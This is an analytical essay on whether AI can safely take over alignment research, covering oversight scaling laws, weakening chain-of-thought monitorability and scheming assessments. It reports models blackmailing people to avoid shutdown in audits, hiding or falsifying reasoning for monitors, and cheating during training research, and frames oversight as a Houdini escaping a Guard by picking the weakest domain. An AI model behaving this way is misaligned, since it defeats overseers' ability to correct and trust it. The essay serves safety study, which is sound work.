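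The experiment supports one of Leike's bets, because Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, since the agents may then produce ideas that are hard for people to verify.

The agents studying weak supervision had strong supervision themselves, because the scoring server had the correct answers and could score every attempt to show whether they had made progress. Anthropic chose the problem for this reason and warns that most alignment problems have no such score. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge fuzzy tasks, but the methods would first have to work without a server that has the answers.

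### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues take a different approach in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), treating oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep a system under control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. They have AI models play both roles and give each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

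p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when the Houdini is 200 points ahead, and 9% of the time when the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues compare them with a rating for general ability and fit a line with two bends. The line is flat at low levels of general ability, where a model can't play the game well and small improvements don't help. The model's skill then rises with its general ability until it has learned nearly everything the game rewards, and the line flattens again.

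The curves matter for jagged systems because the same lead in general ability can produce very different results in different domains. The figures below are invented for illustration:

| Domain | System's lead over the overseer | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Code with good tests | −200 points | 76% |
| Chemistry | +200 points | 24% |
| Persuasion | +400 points | 9% |

The system's average lead is 133 points, which would give the overseer a 32% chance of winning. That figure is wrong for all three domains and much too high for persuasion. If the system were trying to escape control and could choose the domain, the overseer's 9% chance of winning in persuasion would matter most.

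An overseer can also lose ground in a particular domain even when its general ability improves as much as that of the system it supervises. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini start with equal ratings in a domain and both gain 100 points of general ability. The Houdini is on the steep part of its curve and gains 200 points in the domain, while the Guard is near a flat part and gains 50. The Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 30%. In a domain where the Houdini has reached its upper limit, the same general progress would help the Guard. Developers therefore need to measure each domain separately to tell whether better AI assistants are making oversight safer.

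The model has the same limitation as the performance gap recovered, because someone has to know who won each game. The winner is easy to determine if the Houdini's task is to hide a planted flaw that the researchers can reveal afterwards. It is much harder with the research assistant that chooses which true finding to show first, since people may disagree about whether the assistant did anything wrong.

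### When the answer key is wrong

Even in subjects with definite answers, the people who write the answer key may be less reliable than the system they are grading. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. The 50 problems extend known techniques to new cases, and each would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The researchers conclude that some leading models may already surpass the best human physicists at such calculations.

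An answer key that contains experts' mistakes rewards a system for repeating them, as the hospital records in Microsoft's study did. Developers would be unlikely to notice, because people tend to recheck only answers that disagree with the key.

After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their test questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. They changed the grading to accept the choices they had seen, but acknowledge that other ambiguities may remain. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts regraded models' answers, also found broken evaluations.

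Physicists can correct a mistake in an answer key by repeating the calculation. If a system's answer differs from theirs, they can check which answer is right, even if the system is better at such calculations than they are. This works only if overseers treat a disagreement as a reason to check again. It would not settle whether the patients on the pain drug had been harmed, because there is no calculation to repeat.

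The high score also covers only part of a physicist's work. Chandra and colleagues point out that researchers must first decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into concrete calculations, and they still consider human experts necessary for this. Nobody could have written an answer key for those earlier decisions.

### When models stop showing their work

Overseers who can't judge an answer may still be able to read how the system reached it. Many models work through a problem in writing before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring this text for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers. For example, someone who can't follow the chemistry in a plan may still notice if the model writes about what the reviewer would like to hear.

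This check is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used tests that Britain's AI Security Institute runs before models are released to track the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models tested was about six minutes.

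OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion in a study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers traced the change to design decisions, training methods, attempts to save computing power and growing capabilities. They caution that a model's ability to alter its written reasoning does not prove it intends to deceive anyone.

Developers still have some choice over how easy a model is to monitor. Inc. Russia also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a more powerful model that wrote out less reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, so a company that handles millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the more powerful one.

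A 40-minute problem is also much smaller than a research project, and an automated alignment researcher would probably still have to write down a good deal of its reasoning. But the trend matters most in the domains people understand least, where overseers can't check the answer directly and so rely on the written reasoning. They may lose that reasoning before they have anything to replace it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as increasingly critical because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended.

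### Does good behavior carry over?

Supporters of the original plan can reply that overseers don't have to judge every domain. If people train a system to be honest and careful on work they understand, it may be honest and careful on work they don't. A person who tells the truth about money usually tells the truth about other things. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may also already have a general concept of honesty. Training would then only have to bring out that concept, which takes much less supervision than teaching it from nothing. *Co-Supervised Learning* mentions a similar hypothesis, that the final stage of training doesn't have to give a large pretrained model any new abilities.

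The weak-to-strong results somewhat support this, since large models often learn more than their supervisors' labels contain. A follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides better evidence. It dealt with alignment failures instead of labeling accuracy. Claude agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practiced on.

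In the most relevant part of that study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The method used only about 2,000 training examples. A weaker model can therefore considerably improve a stronger one's measured behavior, and the improvement can extend beyond the tests it targeted.

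But Sonnet 5 could use benchmarks to measure which behavior was better, so it only had to find a training method and didn't have to decide what good behavior would be. Anthropic acknowledges that the study covered a narrow set of failures and that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Its protection against cheating relied on visible reasoning too. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts because Opus 4.8's still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models.

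The vault's two reporters also pose a problem for the hopeful reply, because an honest system and one that says what the overseer will believe behave the same way whenever the overseer can recognize the truth. The experiments suggest that models often learn something close to the intended rule, but researchers could tell only because they knew the correct answers to the cases they held back.

Developers could test the reply more directly by combining it with sandwiching. They could train a model to be honest about subjects such as history and programming, using judges who know no chemistry, and leave all chemistry out of this training. Expert chemists would then plant questions on which a false answer would sound better to a layperson than the true one, and check which answer the model gave. If it told the truth in chemistry and in several other fields left out of training, developers would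 have much better reason to trust it on questions slightly too hard for the experts. They would have less reason to trust it on questions far too hard for the experts, because a model may gain more from pleasing the judge instead of telling the truth when the judge understands less.

No version of this test works when the difficulty is a missing concept. An unknown fact about chemistry has a correct answer, so there is a ceiling even if nobody can measure it yet. But people have not settled what counts as harm for the patients on the pain drug, so there may be no correct label to train a ceiling model on. Two models could match doctors' judgments on every familiar injury and still give different answers about these patients, and a score of 1 on the familiar cases would not show which model to follow.

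Developers could at least test whether that happens by training several models on the same familiar cases. If the models disagreed about the drug, developers would know that the training had left the question open and that people needed to decide it. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because models that learned from much the same human writing might all extend the word "harm" in the same way, even if people would choose differently.

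## Whether an unevenly skilled AI can take over alignment research

The plan needs people who can tell good alignment research from bad, and an AI system that can produce good research. It doesn't need anyone to decide whether the pain drug harms its patients. The argument against waiting threatens the plan if AI surpasses its overseers at alignment research before they can trust it, or if its skills in other fields cause serious trouble first.

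### The case for the plan

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike restated the 2023 plan and asked for a model that he and his colleagues would trust more than themselves to do alignment research well. They could follow its work because alignment is their own field. Leike argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, a researcher as good as they are can too.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a similar argument. Building an aligned human-level researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the researcher, and would then have its help with the rest. Carlsmith adds that having such a researcher doesn't commit anyone to a handoff. People could let it work without interruption, check the results as they appeared, and step in if they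 saw a problem.

Leike's optimism came from the progress he saw in 2025. Anthropic tests its models with automated auditing, in which one AI system puts another in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A third system judges the result. Most of the early models trained heavily by trial and error were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some fairly simple training data aimed at this kind of behavior, and the rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. By the end of the year, Claude was also writing almost all of the team's research code, running standard experiments and reading most of the transcripts.

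Leike described all of this as alignment "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet. Once people no longer understand what a model is doing on many tasks, he wrote, improving it will be like raising a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, made a similar assessment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and that they sometimes needed AI help with long transcripts only because there was so much to read.

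Hubinger called automating alignment research "a very good plan" but thought people should also work on the hard problems now instead of waiting for AI to do it. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of those problems, if they appear before AI systems have the research skills to help. He also pointed out that people who have never worked on a problem can't give an AI system much useful feedback on its attempts, and that a race between companies might leave people too little time if they only start work at the end.

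### Do the claims survive 2026?

The claim that models aren't really superhuman is no longer accurate. AI has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof too long for anyone to read, and solved physics calculations that would take a world expert a day. The claim already understated models' abilities in January, given the virology results from 2025. But Leike's plan depends on the narrower claim that alignment researchers can follow alignment research, and none of these achievements refutes that.

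However, reviewing models directly has become less reliable. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models that are hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Hubinger himself wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

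The Axios sources are anonymous, and the article gives few details of the tests. It also says the internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. One researcher warned that models will successfully trick people, but only if companies make them smarter than we are. The article therefore doesn't show that alignment researchers can no longer follow the work, but it suggests that reading a model's reasoning is a weaker check than it was when Hubinger wrote his post. This is consistent with the AI Security Institute's measurements.

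In response, OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's point is especially relevant to an automated alignment researcher, which would work inside the company. Withholding such a system from the public wouldn't protect the research it was working on.

The amount of work is another obstacle to direct review. Anthropic published figures on its own AI use in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further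 automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The monitoring system therefore sends a person about one transcript in every one or two million. This is only part of the human review, since engineers also read agents' work as part of their jobs. But people can understand any transcript they read and still miss nearly all of what the agents do. Overseers here are limited more by time than by understanding, and better monitors could partly make up for the lack of time if people have good reason to trust them.

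### Which research skills come first

The plan would be much safer if AI became able to check research before it became able to produce it. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

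The type of task made a large difference. These figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
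| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents are already good at watching a training run, which should help with oversight. They are much worse at building the environments developers use to train and test models. Alignment researchers need these environments to test how a new model behaves when it could cheat or deceive, so this weakness could hold back safety work in particular.

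OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, agents might complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If a quarter of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 30%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more easy tasks, so that three quarters are easy, the rate rises to 50% even though the agents haven't improved.

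People still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers who pretrained GPT-6.2 Astra said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his or her main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that their work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

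However, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested experiment planning by giving AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models and experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

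These findings may be compatible, because "research taste" covers several skills. Researchers need it to choose the next experiment toward a fixed goal, to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and to judge how far to trust a surprising result. To measure efficiency, Jaffe and Sherburn needed a way to tell which attempts had made more progress, and researchers can train models on tasks where progress can be measured. It is harder to measure whether a project was worth starting, so a model could become better than experts at choosing experiments while remaining a poor judge of what to study.

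Anthropic's figures also show AI doing much of the work without being in charge of it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The company used AI models to rate the work from internal records, and acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI work.

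METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people remained in control of the research.

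Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

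AI can therefore speed up progress well before it is ready to take over alignment research. In the invented five-year example, faster progress would shorten the gap between superhuman coding and human-level planning, but leave people less time to solve problems that arose during that gap. Developers could offset this by giving more of the new research capacity to safety. In one week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing to safety work. Within AI-driven research, the share was 12%. The company considers these estimates conservative, and computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on people.

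### Mistakes nobody makes on purpose

Much of the worry about automated alignment research is that AI systems might sabotage it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automating the research could fail even if no AI system secretly works against its developers. In the version they consider, each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new agent is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimated likelihood is low enough, the developer deploys the new agent and uses it to help assess its successor.

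Producing that estimate involves fuzzy tasks on which people's judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely test a new system by giving it the power to cause a disaster, so they have to study indirect evidence, such as its answers on honesty tests or patterns in its internal activity, and decide how much this reveals. Even when an experiment has a clear result, experts may still disagree about what it means for a more powerful system.

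Training on human approval can make an AI's remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an AI doing alignment research makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training removes 75 of the noticeable errors and none of the others. The AI is now much more accurate, but reviewers will miss 20 of its 25 remaining errors, or 80%. Reviewers who judge the work by the few errors they still find will trust it more than they should. If training also teaches the AI to make its errors more convincing, the number of hidden errors will rise.

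AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers aren't looking for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that reveals to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. A reviewer could correct it in seconds, but might never think to look at the filename. People could also be unable to recognize errors in a safety argument that relies on concepts they don't have.

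Even if every piece of research is sound, people can combine the results badly. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all seem to show a new agent isn't scheming but share an assumption about how AI systems behave, which can make them much weaker evidence than ten independent results. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the tests are independent and reviewers start with even odds that the agent is scheming. An honest agent passes every test, while a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each one. A scheming agent then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

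Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming agent passes every time. A scheming agent then has about a 10% chance of passing all ten, and the probability of scheming after ten passes is about 9%, roughly 90 times higher than the reviewers thought. Ten more tests based on the same assumption would barely change that probability. An automated research program could produce thousands of such tests without reducing the main uncertainty, which is whether the assumption is true.

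Scientists make correlated mistakes too. As Bowkis and colleagues note, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could safely wait for that correction, but in alignment, people might discover an error only when a powerful system causes a catastrophe, so they may need to get the assessment right the first time.

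### Pfau's objection and Leike's reply

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote that paper, had raised several of these concerns with Leike in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*. Pfau was also optimistic that AI would soon greatly speed up alignment research, but he argued that science is trustworthy mainly because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. If one model or a few closely related ones do most of the research, the field loses much of this protection. Researchers also make small judgment calls throughout a project, such as which results to plot, so reviewers can't separate out the parts that require judgment and check only those.

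Leike agreed that correlated errors are a real concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, notice shared errors, and instruct the models to avoid them. He thought most of the small judgment calls don't matter much. To the worry that models would need to generalize beyond human ability, he replied that human-level research doesn't require much of this, because developers can collect examples from alignment researchers. He expected the automated researcher to work out how to go further.

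That reply works best for errors that people can recognize once they see several examples. In the case of the ten tests, however, a reviewer could read every paper carefully and find nothing wrong. To find the error, the reviewer would have to question an assumption the whole field may share. Developers could ask models from different companies to look for such assumptions, though models trained on much of the same writing might share them too.

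In his response to Leike, Pfau worried that models would become too good in ways people couldn't follow. Established researchers often have intuitions they can't fully explain about which projects will be productive. An AI system that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could develop even stronger intuitions. People would then have to either let it choose the direction of research for reasons they didn't understand or give up much of its productivity.

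This is a serious problem for Leike's claim that alignment researchers can follow the work because it is their own field. Grandmasters don't understand some of AlphaZero's moves, even though chess is their own field. Alignment research also has no final score to show whether the system chose the right direction. People could limit the system to directions they understand, and they might accept the loss of speed if every company did the same, though a company in a race would find that harder.

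### Start with research that experiments can test

Carlsmith offers a way to reduce the reliance on human judgment. He distinguishes research by how people evaluate it:

- Some work improves a clear number, such as a model's rate of cheating on a test.
- Much of it resembles ordinary science, in which researchers form hypotheses and test them with experiments or mathematics.
- Conceptual research has no such test, and people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are his main examples.

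Carlsmith would start by automating the first two kinds, because people have a fairly good record of judging them. The automated researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on how to supervise AI, how models generalize and how to detect deception. People would use the results to automate the conceptual work more safely.

One of these experiments might use physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. Researchers train a model on the easiest problems and test it on the second level. If it does well there, they have some evidence that it will also do well on the third. The evidence is stronger if the same pattern holds in many subjects, but a model that is deliberately misleading its developers could behave well on the second level and badly on the third.

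Leike's list of measurable problems fits this order. Researchers can score weak-to-strong generalization by the performance gap recovered, and production models by automated auditing. They can measure how well controls on an untrustworthy system work by having another AI attack them. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which agents improved weak-to-strong training, was this kind of research. Carlsmith's proposal therefore has practical support, and developers can follow it before anyone agrees on what manipulation is.

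But the order isn't strict. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even research with a clear score involves judgment about which behaviors to look for and what the score means. AI agents may later invent the scores themselves, and a flaw in a new score would spread to all the research that tries to raise it. Some conceptual questions also can't be left until last, including when an AI research assistant's influence on its reviewers becomes manipulation.

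Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies in other fields also need reliable evaluation. A company that wants AI to discover medicines has to tell promising research from research that only sounds promising, and it has a strong financial reason to learn how. Its solution might carry over to alignment, but it could arrive too late, because developers may automate AI research long before biology. A failed experiment in most fields also does far less harm than a mistaken safety assessment.

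### What an AI system needs before people defer to it

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt describes the abilities he would want AI systems to have. Full deference, as he uses the term, goes beyond handing over alignment research, because AI systems would also manage other risks and make strategic decisions. If developers have to defer in a hurry, he thinks they should choose systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Less capable systems are easier to oversee and probably less likely to scheme, and they would still work many times faster than people.

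An AI's particular skills matter as well as its overall capability. Greenblatt wants these systems to have good judgment on confusing questions, anticipate safety problems, and make sound strategic decisions when feedback is poor or absent. They should be about as wise as the best human experts in safety research, although those experts disagree a great deal. Greenblatt thinks this disagreement might make the work several times slower without making it fail.

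He would also avoid making the system superhuman at anything that doesn't help much. But he doesn't think narrow superhuman skill is clearly a serious problem in itself, though it may make the system harder to oversee during training, which could encourage bad behavior. For some useful skills, such as proving theorems, he would even consider pushing performance far beyond human ability, because it could speed up safety research without adding as much risk. Mathematics is a good candidate because a proof checker can still verify the system's work as its skill grows.

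People can hand over alignment research in stages. Greenblatt expects developers to defer to AI on some tasks well before they do so on all of them. If a system is trustworthy at everything except strategy, for example, people can keep making the strategic decisions until a later system is ready. Leike similarly suggested in 2023 that researchers hand over one kind of task at a time. This approach suits a jagged system much better than a single date for the handoff. Its main weakness is that the tasks overlap. People who decide strategy will rely on research the system has done and summarized, so they may be less independent of it than they seem.

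The first trusted systems don't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes they will be good enough to improve their own judgment and make each successor more trustworthy, in what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference". If they start out that good, he guesses that the chance of successfully managing the risks is over 90%, even if they have only about a month's lead over the most urgent dangers. That estimate leaves out the chance that people fail to reach this starting point, which is much of the difficulty, and he calls deferring in a rush hugely risky.

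Greenblatt himself worries that a system fit to defer to may already be extremely superhuman in some important ways. Suppose alignment research requires learning from limited experience as efficiently as the best human experts do. A chemist might have 40 years of experience, but a developer could give an equally efficient system the equivalent of 4,000 years. If the system can use the extra experience, it will be far better at chemistry than any human by the time it is ready for alignment research. The same learning ability would make it superhuman in any field with plenty of data.

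Greenblatt guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, because AI can compensate for learning less efficiently with more data and other advantages. He isn't confident about this and offers no solution if he is wrong. In that case, the argument against waiting would be stronger, because developers would have little control over the order in which skills arrive, as in something like Epoch AI's "deep" world.

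### Could the weaknesses make AI safer?

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed the jaggedness index, point out that weaknesses could be useful, because a system that can't do part of a job has to rely on people, who then have a chance to notice a problem or stop it. But a system that is very capable in one area and has little common sense elsewhere could also cause accidents. For instance, an agent might be excellent at finding and repairing faults in a computer network, yet restart a machine without realizing that a hospital is using it.

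Whether a missing skill makes a system safer depends on what the system would need that skill for. A system that can't plan more than a few hours ahead may be unable to run a research program or carry out a long campaign against its developers. Poor philosophical judgment, by contrast, would make a system unfit to take over alignment research but do little to stop it from breaking into computers. Greenblatt notes that AI might be able to seize power without all the skills needed to automate safety research. Developers who wait for those skills could then end up using increasingly dangerous systems that still can't do the research.

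Weaknesses can also disappear faster than safety procedures change. Leading models went from almost no success on ARC-AGI-3 to high scores within a year. A company that relies on people to supply a skill its AI lacks would need to keep testing whether the AI has gained that skill, and to have another safeguard ready for when it no longer needs their help.

A developer can try to shape which skills a model is good at. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

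Removing the material doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general software skills, which the model learns from ordinary programming. This is a single test of one method, and a developer might achieve more by combining it with other training. Still, the result suggests that a company can slow the growth of a dangerous skill but not hold it at a chosen level while the model's other skills improve.

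Persuasion would probably be harder to remove, because a research assistant needs many of the same abilities to explain its work. It has to predict what a reader will misunderstand, choose good examples and answer objections. Developers could leave out material on sales techniques and propaganda, but removing the ability to explain things well would make the assistant much less useful.

Another option is to develop the missing research skills sooner. Leike suggests training models on examples of good research taste. If that fails, models could try many ideas, keep the most interesting findings and replicate them several times. This uses abundant AI labor to make up for poor judgment, and it should work well when an experiment can show which ideas succeeded.

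Generating many ideas and filtering them works less well when people or other models have to judge which ideas are good. If 100 out of 10,000 ideas are good, a filter that keeps all 100 but also accepts 5% of the rest will pass 595 ideas, only 17% of them good. Replication will remove findings that were due to luck, but not those that the filter accepts each time for the same wrong reason. A better filter would need better judgment, which is the skill that is missing. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though it concentrated its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025.
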